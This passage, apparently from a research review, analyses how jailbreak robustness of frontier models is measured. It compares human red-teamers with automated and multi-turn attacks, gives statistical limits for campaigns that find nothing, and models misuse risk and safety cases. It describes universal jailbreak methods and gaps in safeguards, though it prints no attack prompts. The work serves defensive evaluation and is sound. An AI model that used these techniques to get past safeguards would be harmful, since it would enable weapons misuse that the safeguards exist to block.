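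However, these were not 385 separate weaknesses, because the red-teamer reused a small set of effective techniques. The red-teamer also nearly always did best on the same models and domains as random search (the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Timm and colleagues conclude that human direction sharpened attacks on weak points that the random search had already exposed. Human direction also produced more jailbreaks that worked in three or more domains. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave suggests that people are still better than a simple search at recognising a pattern that will generalise.

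Some of this skill looks easy to automate. The random search measured how much each technique raised or lowered the success rate. The red-teamer used five techniques far more often than the program did, and all five raised the rate. A program could use such measurements to choose its next thousand combinations, which would probably close part of the gap. This would help much less against a model that blocks nearly everything, because there would be few successes to learn from.

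An attacker who needs only one jailbreak gains little from human direction on the weaker models. Random search found a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro for an average of $278, so an expert's advice could save at most that much, perhaps a few hours' pay. Expertise should be worth far more against a strongly guarded model, but the red-teamer tried 500 combinations on one and found nothing either.

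The experiment also left out much of what red-teamers normally do. The red-teamer chose all 500 combinations in advance and a program ran them, so nobody could study a refusal and try something different. The experiment compared only one person's choices with random ones, and a different expert might have done much better or worse.

### What a search with fixed attacks misses

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they require a separate, resource-intensive search against each model. It also held back some of its own attacks.

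FAR.AI's leaderboard search found no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but experts at the AI Security Institute had already found one for cybersecurity in six hours. The search also found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the institute's findings, so FAR.AI may have attacked stronger versions. Even so, a model can score zero on the leaderboard soon after experts have jailbroken a version of it within hours.

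Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, less than the leaderboard's lower bound of $14,200. Hiring a skilled person could therefore cost less than random search, even when random search is expensive.

Adaptive attacks can also change which models look safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and attacks that developed over a conversation. In conversations, the success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all the models in conversations, about 8%.

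But Cisco's results match the leaderboard on the widest gaps. Conversational attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against Anthropic's models and 88% of the time against a version of Grok. The Grok figure fell by about half when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, which it expects to make them harder to break, so at lower settings both models may be easier to break than the leaderboard implies.

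The search found no universal biology jailbreak of any of the four models, but grading errors may also have hidden some. Timm and colleagues' automatic graders missed a third of the real biology successes in their validation sample. If the misses were spread evenly, even a method that worked on every biology request would score below the 75% threshold. The sample contained only 60 real biology successes, and the misses are probably uneven, since the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Missed successes are less of a concern for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because people who checked 200 of their answers found none that the graders had missed.

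*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reports in its abstract that a fully automated search produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming. Surviving a long human campaign is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will survive a well-designed automated attack.

### Developers' own automated tests

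Developers' automated tests have moved from fixed prompts towards attackers that adapt. In 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. About 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The tested system was probably close to the one in the February 2025 public demo, which participants broke within a week. A large fixed test can show that a safeguard stops most attacks of a known kind, but people trying to break it will look for the attacks it misses.

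Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 using an automated attacker that could work on a task for up to 400 turns. A program can attack both models with the same skill and persistence. Human testers would struggle to produce such a clean comparison because they get tired, learn from the first model before they attack the second, and drop out. However, people at Amazon found the narrow bypass that led the US government to act.

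OpenAI's automated searches did better than outside testers on GPT-6 Astra. The company has also built GPT-Red, which The Cognitive Revolution lists as an example of adversarial self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other.

The human testers and the automated searches had different information, so their results don't show that programs have overtaken people. OpenAI's searches had inside information about the safeguards that the outside testers lacked. With GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute's experts had the inside information, and FAR.AI's program attacked through the ordinary API.

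| Model | People | Program | Who knew more about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (cybersecurity) | AI Security Institute: universal jailbreaks in every round | FAR.AI: none on GPT-5.6 Sol | The people |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations: none that met the criteria | OpenAI: new jailbreaks | The program |

In both cases, only the better-informed side succeeded. Access may therefore explain these results better than any difference between human and automated attackers. A fair test would give both kinds of attacker the same access to the same version of a model, and a comparable budget.

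### Whether people can keep up with more capable models

Human red-teaming might also lose its value if models become too clever for people to fool. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this by having AI models attack each other. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models so that these would act as attackers, and ran more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The attackers used four methods that imitate human tactics and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

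The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

To describe this relationship, Panfilov and colleagues converted each percentage *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds on the exam minus the target's. Their typical fitted line is:

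log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

They then assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Putting that into the formula gives the following predictions.

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this were right, human testers would soon find very little, and a developer could mistake their failure for evidence of strong safeguards when the model might still be vulnerable to a more capable AI attacker.

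But no people took part in the study. The forecast models a human red-teamer as an AI attacker with the same exam score, and exam scores measure jailbreaking skill only indirectly. The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters. The simulated attackers also started from scratch on each request. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn as they go and reuse what worked on earlier requests, which someone looking for a universal jailbreak needs to do.

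The human evidence so far suggests that capability is a poor predictor of robustness. In the public competition that Davies described, it explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Panfilov and colleagues' curve explained 83%, but they left out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, which they attribute partly to unusually heavy safety training. Those exceptions support the AI Security Institute's view that a developer's effort on safeguards matters most. Capability may predict robustness well only among models with similar safeguards. The simulated study also covered a wide range of targets, from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, which makes a relationship with capability easier to detect.

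In 2026, the institute's experts still broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards within hours, though models of that generation probably outscore most of them on exams like MMLU-Pro. But the experts don't work unaided, and a person who directs a capable attacking model is limited more by the quality of the tools than by their own exam score. The study therefore supports giving red-teamers strong AI attackers more than it supports doing without red-teamers.

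### How to divide the work

Programs are clearly better than people at testing many attacks across many models and domains. In two separate weeks of testing, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on seven models across five domains. The results showed, for example, that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted biological requests much better than chemical ones. Gleave attributes this to developers having started with biology and to harmful requests being easier to separate from legitimate ones there. The bounty campaigns could not have produced this comparison, because in each one people attacked a single system and sought answers to only a few questions.

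Programs are also better suited than people to repeating a test after an update. The red-teamer's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced about as many as before or more. A claim that the new version was safer would therefore have been accurate only for biology. Repeat tests are useful even when a developer changes nothing. Panfilov and colleagues found that newer, more capable models make better attackers, so a safeguard that once held could fail after someone releases a stronger open model.

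A repeated test becomes less informative as developers learn what is in it. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its report, so they can now block the attacks it describes. That is good for users, but a better score in a later round could reflect only a few specific repairs. FAR.AI plans to revise its set of attacks and add new models. By late 2026, all four developers had released newer models than those in the July results.

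Human red-teamers are still worth paying because they find new kinds of attack. According to Panfilov and colleagues, people discovered several effective strategies that automated methods did not, and these strategies worked on many models. They also note that programs can find strange-looking inputs that people often miss. The two approaches work well together. Gleave considers the strongest attacks to be those in which human-style persuasion gets most of the way to a jailbreak and automated search then makes the method reliable. Experts with automated tools also found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's two-stage cascade that participants in its bounty had missed.

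At Gray Swan, people invent attacks and programs repeat them. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from 19 public red-teaming competitions and has applied them to the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. When the target was GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a low single-attempt success rate is only limited reassurance.

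Only a program can grade hundreds of thousands of answers, but people still have to check a sample, and they make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues re-examined 84 answers on which their automated graders and a human labeller had disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict. The reviewers agreed with the original labeller on 66 and with the graders on 18. The labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology, so they could judge whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, but not whether the instructions would work.

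## What a search that finds nothing can prove

When a campaign finds no universal jailbreak, we can rule out that one was so easy to find that the testers would almost certainly have found it, but we can't prove that none exists. A short calculation shows how much the campaign rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each finding is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which is about 5% when *rT* equals 3. If the true rate were above 3/*T*, a campaign of *T* hours would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. Statisticians therefore call 3/*T* the 95% upper limit on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand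 (1983).

Participants in Anthropic's HackerOne programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The upper limit on the rate of finding one is therefore three per 4,720 hours, or about one per 1,570 hours. The same calculation gives much weaker limits for shorter campaigns.

| Campaign without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Fewest hours per finding (95% limit) | Most findings to expect in 100,000 hours |
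|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne programme, mean estimate | 4,720 | 1,570 | 64 |
| HackerOne programme, low end of the estimate | 3,242 | 1,080 | 93 |
| Anthropic's production system | 1,736 | 580 | 173 |
| Trajectory Labs on Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 25 | 4,050 |

Fifty people attacking a model full time for a year would put in about 100,000 hours. The HackerOne result can't rule out that they would find as many as 64 universal jailbreaks, though this is an upper limit and the true number could be far lower, or zero. To lower the limit to one universal jailbreak per 100,000 hours, an organiser would need 300,000 hours of attacks that found none. That would cost $6 million at the HackerOne programme's average payout of $20 an hour.

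The limits also depend on what counts as a finding. The same campaign would have produced one finding per 520 hours if the nine HackerOne reports with answers to at least seven of the ten questions had counted.

### How little a single success establishes

In the public demo of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. One success is compatible with a very wide range of rates, so the average time to find a universal jailbreak could be much shorter or much longer than 3,700 hours.

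If a demo of this size produced 0.025 universal jailbreaks on average, participants would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. If the average were 5.6, they would have a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Dividing the demo's 3,700 hours by each average gives a 95% range of roughly 660 to 146,000 hours per universal jailbreak. A small team could expect to find one within a couple of months at the low end of that range, while fifty people working full time would need about a year and a half at the high end.

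Ten successes would narrow the range to about a factor of two either way. A developer with a strong safeguard will rarely see ten, so the strength of better safeguards is harder to measure.

### Whether Anthropic's newer systems were harder to break

Bounty participants made 13 high-risk findings in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's last-generation system, and one in 198,000 queries to its production system. The discovery rate fell by a factor of 3.7, but chance could explain the drop.

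The production system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, each of the 14 findings would have had a 22% chance of being against the production system, and the chance of at most one being against it would be about 15% (a one-sided p-value of 0.15). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference established.

The 95% range for the production system's true discovery rate runs from about 160 times lower than the last generation's to 1.8 times as high. The p-value would have reached 0.05 if the production round had continued to about 293,000 queries with no further findings.

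Combining the three later systems, which together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, gives slightly stronger evidence. The p-value for their difference from the previous generation is about 0.045. This only weakly supports the claim that the newer designs as a group were harder to break, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The calculation also treats every finding as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if a few people submitted most of the 13 findings.

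The improvement may still be real, but the bounty counts can't establish it on their own.

### The constant-rate assumption fails in the 2025 demo

All these calculations assume that an hour of attacking is equally likely to produce a finding whether it comes early or late. The demo provides a rough test of that assumption. Sharma and colleagues recorded no full clearances in the first five days and four in the last two.

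The published total of hours covers the whole week, so this calculation assumes that participants worked the same number of hours on each of the seven days. By the rule of three, five days without a clearance put the 95% upper limit at 3/5, or 0.6 clearances a day, so we should expect at most 1.2 in the last two days. Four occurred, and even at the upper limit, the chance of four or more is only about 3%.

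If the clearance rate were constant and effort were spread evenly over the seven days, each of the four clearances would have a two-in-seven chance of falling in the last two days. The chance that all four would is (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%.

Uneven effort could explain some of this, especially because Anthropic announced its prizes on the third day. If participants did at least 47% of their work in the last two days, the chance of all four clearances falling in those days rises to 5% or more. Participants may also have exchanged ideas, in which case the clearances were not independent.

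But late successes have a simpler explanation. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours of work, or more than four eight-hour days. The chance of success in a person's first few hours was therefore close to zero, and it rose as they learned how the system behaved.

This makes the rule of three overstate how much time persistent attackers need. Suppose nobody can find a universal jailbreak in their first 40 hours, but after that a person finds one every 100 hours on average. If 180 people each stop after 26 hours, they find nothing in 4,680 combined hours, and the rule of three gives a limit of at least 1,560 hours per finding. But one person who continues for 240 hours finds two on average, at 120 hours each. The 183 active HackerOne participants averaged about 26 hours each, though some must have worked much longer.

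Survival analysis can avoid the assumption. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a trial before anyone knows how long they will live. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies one such method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, to red-teaming. The curve estimates the share of harmful tasks that remain unbroken after each successive strategy, and accounts for tasks on which the testers ran out of budget.

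In a human campaign, a participant who gave up after 26 hours would count as unsuccessful up to that point and then drop out of the calculation. The curve would show whether the chance of success rises after 30 or 50 hours. To draw it, an organiser would need each participant's hours, not just the campaign total.

### How many independent trials a campaign contains

Kaur argues that hours and queries are often the wrong things to count. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would need a different person to start from the beginning without knowing what the first had learned.

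If we treat each of the 183 active HackerOne participants as one trial, the 95% upper limit on a participant's chance of success is about 1.6%, so up to 16 in 1,000 similar attackers might succeed. This calculation doesn't assume a constant rate of success, but it applies only to attackers who put in about as much work as the participants did. By the same calculation, one failed attempt by one expert team rules out only a chance of success above 95%.

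A single failed campaign can be good evidence that a system is safe if the testers nearly always break unsafe systems and rarely break acceptably safe ones. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

If testers break 90% of unsafe systems (*q*₁ = 0.9) and 10% of acceptably safe ones (*q*₀ = 0.1), one failure to break a system divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. If they instead break 85% of acceptably safe systems, one failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends measuring *q*₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness.

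Anthropic's bounty rounds provide a crude version of this control. Three of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested are known to have had universal jailbreaks. The bounty found universal jailbreaks in two of them but missed those in the third, the two-stage cascade. So its chance of finding a universal jailbreak that exists might be about two in three.

On that figure, the clean result for the production system divides the odds that it has one by three, so someone who was 90% sure beforehand should still be 75% sure. This probably overstates how strong the bounty's evidence is, because our only evidence that two of the three systems were breakable is that the bounty broke them, and the production round was much smaller than the cascade's.

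### Which way the other assumptions err

We need several further assumptions to apply a red-teaming result to real attacks. In the table, "optimistic" means the safeguard looks harder to break than it is.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Testers resemble attackers | Attackers have more skill, time or automated tools | Optimistic |
| | Testers get a grader's feedback or inside information | Pessimistic |
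| Attempts are independent | Many testers try the same well-known ideas | Optimistic |
| The system stays fixed | The developer repairs weaknesses or bans attackers | Pessimistic |
| | An update introduces a new weakness | Optimistic |
| Nobody shares a method | One attacker publishes a jailbreak and thousands use it | Optimistic about the harm |
| Organisers know the hours | Participants overstate how long they worked | Optimistic |

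The errors don't necessarily cancel out. Kaur shows that without an assumption that connects the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm after release, because the testers may never have tried the kind of attack that works.

Lack of independence also affects tests with fixed prompts. If none of 520 independent prompts gets a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%. The limit is higher if the prompts come in groups of 25 that share a template, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. A standard correction then divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 2%.

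*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt. The paper studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, not jailbreaks. In one example, a task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same 1% limit for only ten attempts.

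Jailbreaking is probably closer to the second case. A person who has found a way past one safeguard can usually keep using it while working on the next. So a developer who assumes every failed attempt starts from nothing could greatly underestimate how quickly the risk grows.

Restarting the count after each repair creates another problem. Suppose a system's true discovery rate is at the upper limit, so that a campaign of a given length has a 5% chance of finding nothing. After each finding, the developer makes a repair that has no effect and runs the campaign again. Over ten campaigns, the chance of at least one clean result is 40%. If the developer publishes only the last campaign, the limit calculated from it will be misleading even though the reported hours are accurate.

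### Estimating what the testers missed

When testers do find weaknesses, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many remain. Software engineers have borrowed a method for this from biologists, who catch, mark and release animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's weaknesses, so we might guess that its eight are 40% of all the weaknesses. That suggests a total of 20. The two teams found 14 between them, which would leave six undiscovered.

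This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, and it is useless when nobody finds anything. The 13 findings against the last-generation system might have been enough for a rough estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many exploited the same weakness.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related idea, the Good–Turing estimate. Under this estimate, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If five of 13 findings each involved a method that appeared in no other finding, the chance that the next finding will involve a new method is about five in 13, or 38%.

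Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%. With an automatic grader and spot checks, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

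The method requires test tasks that come from real use or differ from it in a known way. This requirement is reasonable for coding tasks, since a developer can sample past requests. It is a poor fit for jailbreaks, because nobody knows how likely attackers are to try each technique, and attackers deliberately look for techniques the developer has not seen.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

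When a search finds no jailbreak, counting the refusals doesn't show that some prompts came much closer to succeeding than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to predict how a model would behave when given far more prompts than they had tested.

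They began by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Repeated sampling can't practically measure a chance as small as one in 100 million, so in most experiments they instead calculated the model's probability of producing one specific harmful reply, or a key word in it.

The researchers then converted each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare events such as record floods, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line at high scores. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores, which belong to the most dangerous prompts, and extended it to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

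An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. In the first two rows, the exponent of the probability halves from 8 to 4 as the number of prompts rises tenfold. The method assumes that this pattern continues.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
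| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but the developer would not learn that one prompt in 100,000 might jailbreak the model one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They forecast results for sets of prompts up to about a thousand times the size of the sets the forecasts were based on. A popular model can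 receive billions of prompts a day, so a real forecast would have to extrapolate much further than they could check.

The main limitation for jailbreaks is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. The attackers in the study also did not adapt to the model's replies. The method can therefore predict the effect of sending many more prompts of a familiar kind, but not the effect of a new kind of attack, which is what bounty organisers pay people to invent.

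In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of any harmful reply, not just one chosen in advance. They altered a model's internal state to make harmful replies more common and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so a reply 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a reply. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

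Their results also show how misleading it can be to try each prompt only once. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they asked each once and took the model's most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, without any jailbreak. Repeated sampling also changed which of two models looked safer.

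Developers could use this method on their own models, but outsiders usually can't, because it requires access to the model's internal state. It also measures the risk from one exact wording at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a very low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by rewriting it.

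## From attack effort to an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how much harm people could do with it. That depends on the effort needed to jailbreak the model, but also on how many people attempt something dangerous, how much the model would help them, and how soon the developer would notice and stop them.

### A process with many steps

Sharma and colleagues included a simple calculation of this kind in an appendix to the original classifier paper. The simplest version of their model is the earlier ten-step example, with a 60% chance of success at each step and about a 0.6% chance of completing all ten.

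The full model also counts partial answers. Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker gets a fully detailed answer for 60% of steps and a half-detailed one for the other 40%. A step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. That makes the chance of success per step 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, compared with 95% for someone using an unguarded model. Over ten steps, the guarded attacker's chance is about 7%, which is twelve times the simple estimate.

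Over 50 steps, the guarded attacker's chance falls to about 1 in 470,000, while the unguarded attacker's is about 1 in 13. On these averages, the classifiers cut the chance of success by a factor of about 36,000. (Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000. The average reduction is smaller because a few lucky attackers do much better than the rest.)

This large reduction depends on the attacker never getting a second try. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions. The table shows the effect of letting the attacker repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success as before.

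| | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded, no retries | 7% | 0.0002% |
| Unguarded, no retries | 60% | 8% |
| Guarded, one retry per step | 58% | 7% |
| Unguarded, one retry per step | 98% | 88% |

With one retry, the classifiers reduce the chance of completing 50 steps by a factor of only 13. Real retries would help a novice less, because the novice may not realise for weeks that a step has failed, and the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

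The steps are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all attackers have a method that works on 90% of steps, and the other half have a method that works on 30%. The average is still 60%, but in the simplest version of the model the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes ten steps rises from 0.6% to 17%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the half with the better method.

Uneven difficulty across steps helps the defender. If nine steps succeed 65% of the time and one succeeds only 15% of the time, the average is again 60%, but the chance of completing all ten is 0.3%. A developer who can reliably block one essential step therefore makes the whole task much less likely to succeed, unless attackers can find that step elsewhere.

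Sharma and colleagues are right to present their model only as an illustration, because the ten-step result ranges from 0.3% to 58% under these different assumptions.

### From red-teaming hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but once the model has them, the developer must base the argument on the safeguards.

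Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than some threshold amount of expected harm, meaning the harm from each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The procedure has five stages:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
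2. Red-teamers try to get answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's), which gives a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
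4. The developer combines the curves with estimates of how long novices would persist and how their chance of success grows with time.
5. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

The central formula is:

expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The safeguards change only *p*. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success that much later.

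In an example with invented numbers, ten novices a year attempt an attack, each success causes $1 billion in damage, and every novice gives up after 60 days. With an unguarded assistant, a novice's chance of success is 0.5% after 20 days, 3% after 48 days and 4% after 60 days. Without any assistant, it is 0.1% after 60 days.

| Situation | Chance of success within 60 days | Expected damage per year | Increase due to the assistant |
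|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $10 million | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 4% | $400 million | $390 million |
| Safeguards make every request take three times as long | 0.5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Attacker spends 12 days finding a universal jailbreak | 3% | $300 million | $290 million |

One bounty participant reported spending about 100 hours, or twelve eight-hour days, on the universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. In this example, requiring that much effort prevents only a quarter of the damage, because the attacker has to find the jailbreak only once and then has 48 days of unrestricted help. A novice would probably take longer than an experienced participant. If attackers took ten times as long, they would all give up before finding a jailbreak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much slower novices are than red-teamers, and a cautious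 developer would have to assume that they are no slower.

### The weakest premises

Most of the other inputs come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Test results only partly reduce this uncertainty. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but all of them still made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledges that such scores are hard to translate into real-world help, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. It rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", which is difficult to compare with a numerical threshold.

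The safety case also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but a widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The case covers only novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. This scope fits biology better than hacking, where a few answers may be enough. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster threats as an open problem.

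Another premise is that the safeguards stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues support it by citing the developer's own policies and the lack of any outsider likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards, but developers can also make mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the disclosure retroactively worsened the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not beyond "low". The danger is limited because the chats came from contractors rather than the general public. Still, thousands of hours of attacks on the classifiers could not have revealed that some traffic never reached them.

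Clymer and colleagues built their example on *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan from Britain's AISI. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and finally explains why this is sufficient. Stating the requirement first helps keep the developer from choosing one to fit the results.

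### Catching a jailbreak before it does much harm

Safeguards that someone will eventually break can still be good enough if the developer notices and repairs the weakness in time. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps paying red-teamers after release and lets them look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is projected to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month is fast enough. But the three-month figure comes from example settings, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts.

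The argument depends on how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, how likely the developer is to detect its use, how long a repair takes, and how quickly the method spreads. In another invented example, an attacker has a secret universal jailbreak and needs twelve weeks of help. The developer has a 20% chance of noticing in each week of use, and a repair then takes one week. To finish, the attacker must go unnoticed for the first eleven weeks, which has a probability of 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

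| Help needed | Weekly chance of detection | Time to repair | Chance that the attacker finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 20% | 1 week | 9% |
| 12 weeks | 20% | 4 weeks | 17% |
| 12 weeks | 5% | 1 week | 57% |
| 1 week | 20% | 1 week | 100% |

The effort needed to find a jailbreak determines how many people reach this stage. If ten people a year want to try and the difficulty stops nine of them, about one attacker finishes every twelve years in the case shown in the first row.

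Sharing removes that barrier but makes detection more likely. Suppose the number of users doubles every week and each has the same 20% weekly chance of alerting the developer. The developer then has about a 96% chance of noticing by the end of the fourth week. Hardly anyone could complete a twelve-week project, but everyone who needed only a few days of help would already have it. The argument is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

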